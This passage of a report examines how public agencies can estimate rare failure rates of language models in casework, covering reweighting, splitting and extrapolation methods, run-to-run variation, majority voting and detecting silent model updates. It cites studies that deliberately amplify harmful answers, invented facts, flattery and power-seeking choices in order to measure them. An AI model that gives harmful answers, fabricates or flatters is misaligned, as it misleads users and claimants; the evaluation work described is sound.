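| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increases are large, but some of that could come from errors by the judge model, which marked 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests that produced no harmful answers would appear to have produced at least one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms do not explain most of the increase, unless the judge made more of them on the other models' answers.

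Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Angell and colleagues report that 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct-sampling estimates used for comparison are themselves imprecise at that level, because 10,000 runs would contain only about one failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, the 95% interval from 10,000 runs is about 0.05% to 0.18%. They also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

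Angell and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on mistakes closer to those that worry a benefits office. They estimated how often two models invented facts or told users what they wanted to hear, using 20 leading questions for each fault. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when failures were rarest. Twenty questions designed to provoke a fault cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary work, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

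Rewording a request could greatly change its failure probability. The researchers had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. If the same is true of casework, two claimants who describe the same circumstances in different words could face very different chances of an error. Even a very precise estimate for one case would then be little help in predicting the next, so an agency would have to repeat the estimate on many randomly chosen cases and average the results.

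Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewordings at random and used estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. The predictions were close. However, versions of the same request probably fell on both sides of the split, which makes this an easier test than predicting failures on new kinds of request.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine an altered model with extrapolation. They compare a model before and after the extra training that should suppress a fault, and reverse the effect of that training until the fault is common enough to count. They then estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the real model. Suppose the rate is 10% at five steps from the real model, and each step back divides it by 6. The real rate is then

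10% / 6⁵ = 0.0013%.

If each step really divides the rate by 5, the answer is 0.0032%, about 2.5 times as high, so a small error in the slope matters.

In the main example, the model has to write a line of code that compares two secret codes safely. A plain comparison counts as a failure because its running time can reveal information about the secret. The versions from before and after the extra training typically each produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so a tester could not tell whether the training had helped. Direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs to settle the question. Across 41 comparisons, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurement. ALE estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 marked outputs.

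In the study, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. Extrapolation did better on longer code with several possible faults, where reweighting was sometimes far off because the altered model did not reproduce all of them. A summary of a 50-page interview can go wrong in far more ways than a line of code, so reweighting may also be inaccurate for casework.

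In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, sample rare behaviour without building an altered model. They repeatedly rewrite the end of an existing answer and tend to keep versions that are closer to the rare behaviour. They vary how strongly they favour those versions and combine the results. They tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read. They chose that model because they could generate millions of stories with little computing power, and they say that applying the methods to commercial models will take much more work.

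### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Subset simulation is a method that engineers developed to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. It replaces one very small probability with several larger ones. For a language model, it works like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 random prompts and score how severe each output is.
2. Keep the 100 most severe. The mildest of these sets a threshold that 10% of outputs reach.
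3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts, and accept a change only if the new output still reaches the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again. The rules for proposing changes keep the prompts in the proportions in which they would naturally occur beyond the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the outputs count as the failure of interest.

If it takes three rounds of selection to get there, and 30% of the last set are failures, the estimated rate is

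0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

The test needs 3,700 outputs because each new set reuses 100 old ones. On average, 3,700 ordinary runs would contain about one failure, far too few for a useful estimate.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues present a version of this method that needs only prompts and responses. They looked for answers that wasted computing time by running far too long or repeating themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium level of reasoning, they used successive thresholds of 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, with a target of 6,000. About 23% of the last set reached the target, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300.

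That figure applies only to the prompts they used, which were nothing like casework. Their software built each prompt by turning random numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another language model. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Changing the model that supplied the vocabulary could shift the measured rate by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nemotron model exceeded the 20,000-token limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often these faults occur in real use.

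They ran their method five times in each of four settings, and the average estimate in each setting fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, and estimates for much rarer failures have not been checked.

To apply subset simulation to benefit letters, an agency would have to make small, realistic changes to a person's file and know how common the changed file would be among real claimants. It would also need a scale of severity. The length of an answer varies by degrees, but a letter either gives the right appeal deadline or doesn't, so there may be no "almost wrong" letters to build the next step from.

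*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) instead splits the process of writing an answer, using a method adapted from physical simulations. The software starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies those that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that their total stays the same.

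Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to fail. These two have a combined weight of 0.02. The software replaces them with 50 copies that have a weight of 0.0004 each, and reduces the other 98 answers to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. All 100 then continue independently. If five of the copies end in a failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure probability is

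5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the software groups the partial answers. If the software is bad at spotting the promising ones, the estimate will be less precise. Their version takes its signals from the model's internal calculations. Since all the text comes from the original model, a tester can also reuse the answers if the definition of failure changes, for example if an agency tightens its marking standard halfway through a test. Importance sampling is less flexible, because an altered model that produces plenty of one kind of failure may produce very few of another.

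### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points, but it would badly mislead an agency. Researchers therefore score estimation methods by the ratio between the estimated and true rates instead of the difference.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for language models and tested several methods on very small ones. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token, where the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which they applied to the inputs, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal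 values, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling gave an estimate of zero when it found no input that produced the token, and the score they used to compare methods is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available in a real test.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite for a zero and lets the tester choose which errors cost more. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

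the integral from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the relative weight of overestimates and underestimates. The next table shows the penalty for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, with ε ignored and the results scaled so that they don't depend on q.

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
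| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu compared their new splitting method with an older method that tends to overestimate. Which method did better depended on α, which sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, the new method did better on two of three small models and almost tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

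An agency should decide which error is worse before it chooses a method. If it overestimates how often summaries omit accounts of torture, staff will spend time on unnecessary checks. If it underestimates the rate, people may lose asylum claims they should have won, which is a reason to set α high. The score is for researchers, because computing it requires the true probability. A method that scores well on small models, where that probability is known, may not do as well on a large model reading case files.

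### What a public body could use today

Access to the model rules out several methods for agencies that use a commercial service.

| Method | Access needed | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Repeated runs, or token probabilities | Dangerous information, power-seeking choices |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's internal weights | Harmful answers, invented facts, flattery |
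| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Full token probabilities from two versions of the model | Faulty computer code |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses only | Over-long and repetitive answers |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The model's internal calculations | Toxic stories and other unsafe text |

If the Home Office's asylum tools run on GPT-4o, as Open Rights Group says, the department can't look inside the model and would have to ask OpenAI to run most of these tests. Researchers at the Canadian child-welfare agency ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, so the agency could use any method in the table that needs internal access, if it could find people with the skills.

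It is also unclear whether results about harmful answers carry over to mistakes in casework. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a harmful answer is often one the model could give but usually doesn't, and making such answers more common is fairly easy. But when a model misreads a hospital's initials or applies an outdated rule, training may not have suppressed the mistake. The model may be wrong about that case on every run, in which case studying other runs will not reveal the problem.

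When failures are rare, an automatic judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Importance sampling can make this worse. In the earlier example, the 100 failures have a weight of 0.001 each, but all 1,000 weights average about 1, so a typical correct output has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags just one of the 900 correct outputs, the estimate becomes 12 times too high. With only 101 flagged outputs, people can check them all by hand, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find failures that the judge missed.

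Every estimate also depends on the assumed mix of cases. Replaying past traffic on a new model gives a realistic mix but few examples of a rare failure. An agency that knows its own work can do better with a stratified sample that includes more of the cases where it expects trouble. This amounts to importance sampling on the cases instead of the model, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

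Suppose that 20,000 of the 2 million letters sent each year go to people who have received two decisions, and staff suspect that the model confuses the dates. They check 2,000 of these letters at random and find 20 with the wrong appeal deadline. The error rate is 1% in a group that makes up 1% of the caseload, so this problem alone produces an overall failure rate of 0.01%, or about 200 letters a year. A simple random sample of 2,000 from all 2 million letters would have had an 82% chance of containing none of them.

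The approach only measures the kinds of failure that staff anticipated. If they also check 2,995 of the other letters and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that group is 0.1%, so there could still be almost 2,000 failures a year. The agency can check for some failures directly instead of estimating them. For example, ordinary software can calculate an appeal deadline from the date of the decision and compare it with the date in every letter before it goes out.

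## Why does the same model give different answers to the same case?

An agency that sends the same file to the same model twice may get two different answers, even after turning off every setting it can that adds randomness. This variation barely affects a failure rate measured over thousands of cases, because good and bad runs average out. It matters much more to a person whose case gets a bad run. It also determines whether an agency can remove failures by running each case several times and taking the most common answer.

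### Random choice and temperature

The main cause is deliberate randomness in how the software picks each token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model is about to say whether an appeal should succeed, and gives "allowed" a probability of 60% and "refused" 40%. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, "allowed" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

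Agencies can't always choose the temperature setting. For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues used eight models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which did not let them set the temperature for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the token probabilities.

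*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the variation mainly to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A claimant's summary can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text leaks into it. Many engineers thought the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but a typical calculation repeated 1,000 times on the same inputs for the article gave exactly the same result each time.

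The rounding usually makes no difference, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one ranks first, and the model then writes the rest of the answer from a different starting point. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and soon after it they stopped matching token for token.

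Other parts of the service can also change the result. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on making a whole serving system repeatable, points to the software that splits up long prompts and reuses earlier calculations. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest that a cloud service may send identical requests to machines whose hardware rounds numbers differently. They could not confirm this because the companies do not disclose how they run their models.

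### What repeatable output costs

He rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. Before the change, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Afterwards, all 1,000 were identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the first version took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers and an improved version took 42, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

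Later measurements of how much repeatable output slows a model vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that the repeatable mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, cut output by 56% even when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, then rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with fixed-order calculations. They recovered much of this by padding every batch to the same size while the model writes its answers. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that repeatable output adds only about 1.8% to response time on one family of Nvidia processors. Its engineers tuned their software for that hardware, so other systems may not match the figure.

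An agency that runs its own model can probably accept slower output for casework, where a delay of seconds rarely matters. An agency that buys access to a commercial model depends on the provider to offer repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model on the same hardware and software, so a model update can still change the answers. If a repeatable system gets a case wrong, rerunning the case will produce the same wrong answer.

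### Changes of wording and changes of outcome

Much of the variation between reruns is harmless. In He's test, the first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 texts. After that, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which are both correct.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) ran everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different responses divided by the number of runs averaged 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99% for both. A model that gave the same response every time would score 3% to 5%, which is one response divided by 30 or 20 runs.

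Nicholson interprets the 24% as the share of runs that give a different answer, but the measure can't show that. The Feynman test scored only 8% on the same measure, yet its most common text appeared in just 78 of the 1,000 runs. The measure also counts a changed comma as a new answer, so we can't tell from it how often the advice itself changed.

Extraction tasks come closer to testing whether a model's answers differ in substance. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in sets of written instructions, repeating each request two to five times. The lists were not all the same in 72% of the combinations of model and instructions, although most of the rules were already marked in the text and the models were largely copying. The most consistent models were not necessarily the most accurate.

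Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, with the laws and cases cited on each. They ran it twice on 50 judgments at temperature zero with a fixed seed, which is meant to make any random choices repeat. The first run found 78 issues and the second 83, and an expert matched 63 of them. Their measure of agreement is twice the number of shared items divided by the total from both runs:

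2 × 63 / (78 + 83) = 78%.

The next table compares this with the agreement between two tax-law experts, and between the model and each expert.

| Compared | Issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 88% | 97% |
| Model and expert | 73–84% | 74–75% |
| Two runs of the model | 78% | 73% |

Two runs of the model agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with the experts. The two runs had no citation in common in seven of the 63 matched issues. Piccioli and colleagues compared the runs without filtering out invented citations. Filtering would have raised the agreement between runs.

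They conclude that much of the gap between the model and the experts comes from random variation. A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If the model had a 75% chance of finding each relevant citation on each run, and never added the same wrong one twice, two runs would agree on about 56% of citations. If it made the same errors every time, the runs would agree on 100%. The actual figure is 73%, so some errors probably recur on every run and others don't.

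A model's overall score can stay steady even if its answers to individual cases change. Palacios and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove names, dates and other identifiers from 100 clinical notes in five separate trials. Its score was 0.918 on a scale from 0 to 1, and varied by only about 0.001. The notes contained 5,322 identifiers. Even if the model had an independent 4% chance of missing each one on every run, the share missed would typically vary by only about 0.3 of a percentage point. The model could therefore miss different patients' names on each run with little effect on the total missed.

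Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether a model picks a different winner when asked about the same case again. They took 500 US federal appeal cases in which one judge had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. Then they asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Answers that matched the court's |
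|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Twenty runs will miss some of the variation, because a model with a 1% chance of giving the less common answer on each run has only an 18% chance of giving it at least once in 20. However, the test deliberately used questions on which judges disagreed, and the models date from 2024. Routine benefit claims, most of which have a clear answer, would probably produce far fewer reversals. Claude was much more consistent than GPT-4o but no more accurate, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

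### Failures that recur and failures that don't

Two systems can both have a 5% failure rate even if one always fails on the same 5% of cases and the other has a 5% chance of failing on any case each time it runs. The table shows the expected results for each system if an agency runs 1,000 cases five times each.

| Failures in five runs | Cases, same 5% always fail | Cases, 5% chance on every run |
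|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 774 |
| One | 0 | 204 |
| Two | 0 | 21 |
| Three or four | 0 | 1 |
| Five | 50 | 0 |

Both systems produce 250 failures in 5,000 outputs. In the first, the reruns reveal nothing beyond what a single run shows. In the second, five runs per case reveal at least one failure in 23% of cases, since 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

An agency can mark only a limited number of outputs, so it has to choose between testing more cases and rerunning each case more times. Runs of the same case form a cluster, so the design effect described earlier applies, with runs per case in place of letters per office. Here ρ is 1 if a case that fails once fails on every run, and 0 if every case has the same chance of failing on each run. The next table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a failure rate of 5%.

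| How 1,000 outputs are divided | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, one run each | ±1.4 | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |
| 200 cases, five runs each | ±3.0 | ±2.3 | ±1.4 |
| 50 cases, 20 runs each | ±6.0 | ±4.4 | ±1.4 |

If every output takes the same effort to mark, a new case is always at least as informative as a rerun. Counting reruns as new cases can also make the model look more reliable than the evidence supports. Sixty cases run five times each make 300 outputs, and if none fails, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 1%. But if a case that fails once would fail on every run, the agency has in effect tested only 60 cases, and the limit is about 5%.

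The agency can estimate ρ by running some cases twice. If θ is the failure rate and d is the share of cases that fail on exactly one of the two runs, then

ρ = 1 − d / [2θ(1 − θ)].

Suppose a model runs 400 cases twice each and fails 40 of the 800 runs. Ten cases fail both times and 20 fail once. Then the failure rate θ is 5%, the share of cases where the two runs disagree, d, is also 5%, and the correlation between runs, ρ, is about 0.47.

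Reruns become more attractive when the second output is cheaper to mark. Suppose an expert needs 25 minutes to read a transcript and list what the summary must contain, then five minutes to mark each summary. The most efficient number of runs per case is

√[(25 / 5) × (1 − ρ) / ρ],

which is about 2.4 in this example. Running each case twice would give the same precision as single runs for about 14% less marking time. That is a modest saving, so most agencies could simply run a few hundred cases twice to estimate ρ and spend the rest of the budget on new cases.

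### Majority voting

If a task has two possible answers, an agency can run the model three times and take the answer that appears at least twice. When the chance of failure on a case is p and the runs are independent, the vote fails with probability

3p² − 2p³.

| Chance of failure in one run | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
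| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Voting would cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.7% in the system where every case has a 5% chance of failing, but it would leave the other system at 5%. On cases that the model usually gets wrong, voting makes a failure more likely. Temperature zero has a similar effect on one-word answers, because the model always takes the likeliest word. If the wrong word has a 40% chance, the answer is always right, barring rounding effects, but if it has a 60% chance, the answer is always wrong.

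A vote among different models could correct errors that one model always makes, provided the others don't share them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a majority vote of three models sorted mobile-app reviews slightly better than the best single model did. On harder questions, models may make the same mistakes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, although each matched the court only about half the time. The summaries may have led all three to favour the same side.

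Voting is also hard to apply to summaries, because two good ones rarely use the same words. An agency could apply voting to single facts, such as whether a claimant reported an arrest, but would have to specify those facts beforehand.

It may be more useful to send a case to staff whenever two runs reach different outcomes. In the system where failures are random, this would flag 9.5% of cases. If staff resolved all of those correctly, the only remaining failures would be the 0.25% of cases in which both runs failed. The same check would catch no failures in the system that always fails on the same cases.

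### Is an outcome that depends on the run arbitrary?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare a model's inconsistent answers to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard custody question by tossing a coin and was permanently removed from office by the state's Supreme Court. The comparison is strongest when a model's answer decides the case. If one run says that a claimant qualifies and another says she doesn't, and the difference comes from how busy a server was, no official can give her a reason for the result that relates to her claim. When a caseworker makes the decision, chance can still affect what they read, because one run may leave out an account of torture that another includes.

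The usual reply to criticism of inconsistent answers is that people vary too. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, accepts that identical questions should get identical answers, but points out that lawyers may also answer the same question differently. The judges in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 cases also reached different answers to the same questions. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments, as two judges' opinions might.

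Inconsistency among officials excuses a model's inconsistency only if the model varies no more than they do, and an agency has to measure that. In the Italian study, two experts agreed on citations far more often than two runs of the model did. On tasks where officials often disagree, a model could be more consistent than they are. A fair comparison would give the same files to two officials and to two runs of the model, and count how often the outcomes differ within each pair.

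An agreement rate also doesn't measure differences in how officials and models explain their decisions. A claimant can ask an official to explain a decision and challenge the explanation on appeal. A model can also give reasons, but if it gives equally good reasons for the opposite result on the next run, its reasons don't explain why the claimant lost.

With repeatable output, a reviewer could reproduce exactly what the caseworker saw, and the answer would no longer depend on server load. But repeatable output would not remove the effect of wording described in the last section. When Nicholson slightly reworded her prompts at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's score for different texts rose from 24% to 57%. An agency therefore needs to test reworded versions of the same case as well as exact repeats.

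Variation between runs also lets staff rerun a case until they get the outcome they want. If a model recommends refusal on 20% of runs, someone who wants a refusal has a 67% chance of getting one within five runs. An agency can guard against this by saving every run with the case file and setting a rule, before anyone sees the results, for which run counts.

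## What happens to the failure rate when the model is updated?

A model's output is repeatable only until the next update. A new version may fail more or less often, and even if the rate stays the same, the failures may affect different people. An agency therefore has to notice each change and test again, often with less time than it had the first time.

The failure rate can move for several reasons:

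- The provider announces a replacement and a date on which the old version will stop working.
- The provider makes a silent change to the model or to the machines that run it.
- The agency rewrites its prompt, or someone edits the documents that the system looks up. If the Home Office revises a country note, its policy search tool may answer differently although the model is the same.
- The cases or the rules change (input drift). If Parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit, a model that learned the old limit in training may keep giving it, and failures will rise overnight.

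An agency can run both versions on both old and recent cases to separate the effect of the new version from that of input drift. The failure rates below are invented.

| | Cases from last spring | Cases from this month |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 8% |
| New version | 7% | 6% |

This month's cases are harder than last spring's, and the new version fails on fewer of them than the old version does. An official who saw only the old version's 5% failure rate last spring and the new version's 6% rate this month might blame the update for the rise. If the agency had tested only on last spring's cases, it would have rejected the new version. The agency can compare both versions on both sets of cases only while the old version still runs, and the provider decides how long that is.

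### Pinning a version

Pinning means keeping a system on one named version of a model. Varshney (2026), a member of Microsoft's support staff, explained on a help forum that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can let a system move to each new default version or pin it to one version until that version is retired.

Microsoft sells a separate service, Azure Government, to US public bodies. Under its terms, a model is normally available for 18 months from its commercial launch. Customers with a running system get a notice at least 60 days before the model's retirement and another at least 30 days before. The replacement usually reaches the government service only about 30 days before the old version stops. Customers can try it in the commercial service from about 90 days before retirement, but an agency that is not allowed to put claimants' files there would have to use invented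 or public files.

Thirty days' notice leaves an agency very little time to test a new version. At half an hour per output, marking the new version's work on 1,000 past cases takes 500 hours, which would occupy more than three people full time for the month. An agency that starts collecting test cases when the notice arrives will probably not finish in time.

Once a version retires, requests to it return an error. Microsoft automatically moves standard systems to the replacement if it is available in the same region and type of service, but customers who pay for reserved capacity have to move their own systems. An automatic upgrade keeps the service running, possibly on a version that nobody at the agency has tested. For asylum summaries, an outage is probably safer than an untested version, because caseworkers can still read the transcripts.

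The table gives retirement dates for the versions that matter most to systems built on GPT-4o. The dates come from Microsoft's schedules for its government and commercial services as of mid-2026, except the commercial date for the November version, which comes from Private DevOps, a technology vendor. Microsoft may have changed some dates since.

| Version | Azure Government (US) | Commercial Azure |
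|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2027 | 14 October 2026 |

In the government service, GPT-4.1 replaces both versions of GPT-4o. On the commercial schedule, a customer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 on 1 October would have to move again two weeks later. Microsoft suggests GPT-5.1 as the commercial replacement for the May version.

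These dates may already have affected the Home Office. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) says the asylum summarisation tool runs GPT-4 on Azure, while the later briefing by Alsherif and Deen names GPT-4o. If the briefing is right, and if the tool uses commercial Azure and Microsoft kept to its schedule, the tool's model was retired on 1 October, about five months after the tool went live. Neither the pilot's 9% nor the 22% from the later spot checks would then describe the model now in use. The two figures may also describe different versions of the model, because the November 2024 version is newer than both phases of the pilot.

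A suitable replacement is not always available. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three GPT-5.6 models for US government customers in September. But in *Open AI model continuity plan for Standard Deployments in Australia East*, an adviser posting as osloman (2026) described a customer that had to keep its data in Australia. The most advanced OpenAI model it could get there under its type of contract was GPT-4o, and that version was due to retire in June. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely, though input drift can still raise the failure rate.

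### Detecting a silent change

The service behind a pinned model version can still change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults that affected its service in 2025 without any change to customers' own systems. One misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

Running a full test every hour would reveal such faults but cost too much. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper check that uses the probabilities behind a single token:

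1. Send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this several times and average the figure for each token, because the numbers fluctuate between identical requests.
3. Do the same later, and take the average absolute difference between the earlier and later figures across all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the two sets of responses together many times, split them at random, and recalculate the difference. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service has probably changed.

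The reply to "x" is useful because extra training or compression usually alters numbers throughout a model, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method scored the altered one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67% for a method that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer answers.

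They then tracked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these were real. The researchers flagged only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, which should exclude most false alarms but could miss small changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

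Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Most of the endpoints in the study probably served open-weight models, so this does not show that closed models are much more stable. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers flagged one change to GPT-4o on Azure in the second half of 2025, but they give no version date for that endpoint, so the change may have been an ordinary upgrade.

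A detected change does not show that quality has fallen, since the cause could be new hardware that gives equally good answers. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the software splits text. Quality can also fall without triggering the alarm, for example if a provider shortens answers but leaves the first token unchanged. An alarm of this kind is a reason to rerun a proper test. A later section covers alarms based on live casework.

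Many services do not reveal token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded revealed them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without these probabilities by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model's reply to such a prompt switches between the two tokens, and a tiny change in the model can make it give the same one every time. To find these prompts, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services.

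### Comparing two versions on the same cases

An agency can check whether a new version of the model fails more often by running the old and new versions on a *regression set*, a fixed set of past cases with reference labels that the agency reuses whenever something changes. Markers then judge the outputs without knowing which version wrote them.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
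| Old version right | 875 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 55 |

The old version fails on 80 cases and the new one on 100, so the failure rate rises from 8% to 10%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 930 cases on which the versions do equally well, because they say nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, about half of the other 70 cases should go each way. The test statistic is

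z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) = 2.4.

If the two versions had the same failure rate, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the agency had tested each version on a different random sample of 1,000 cases and found the same 8% and 10%, z would be only about 1.6. The agency would need about 2,300 cases per version to match the paired test.

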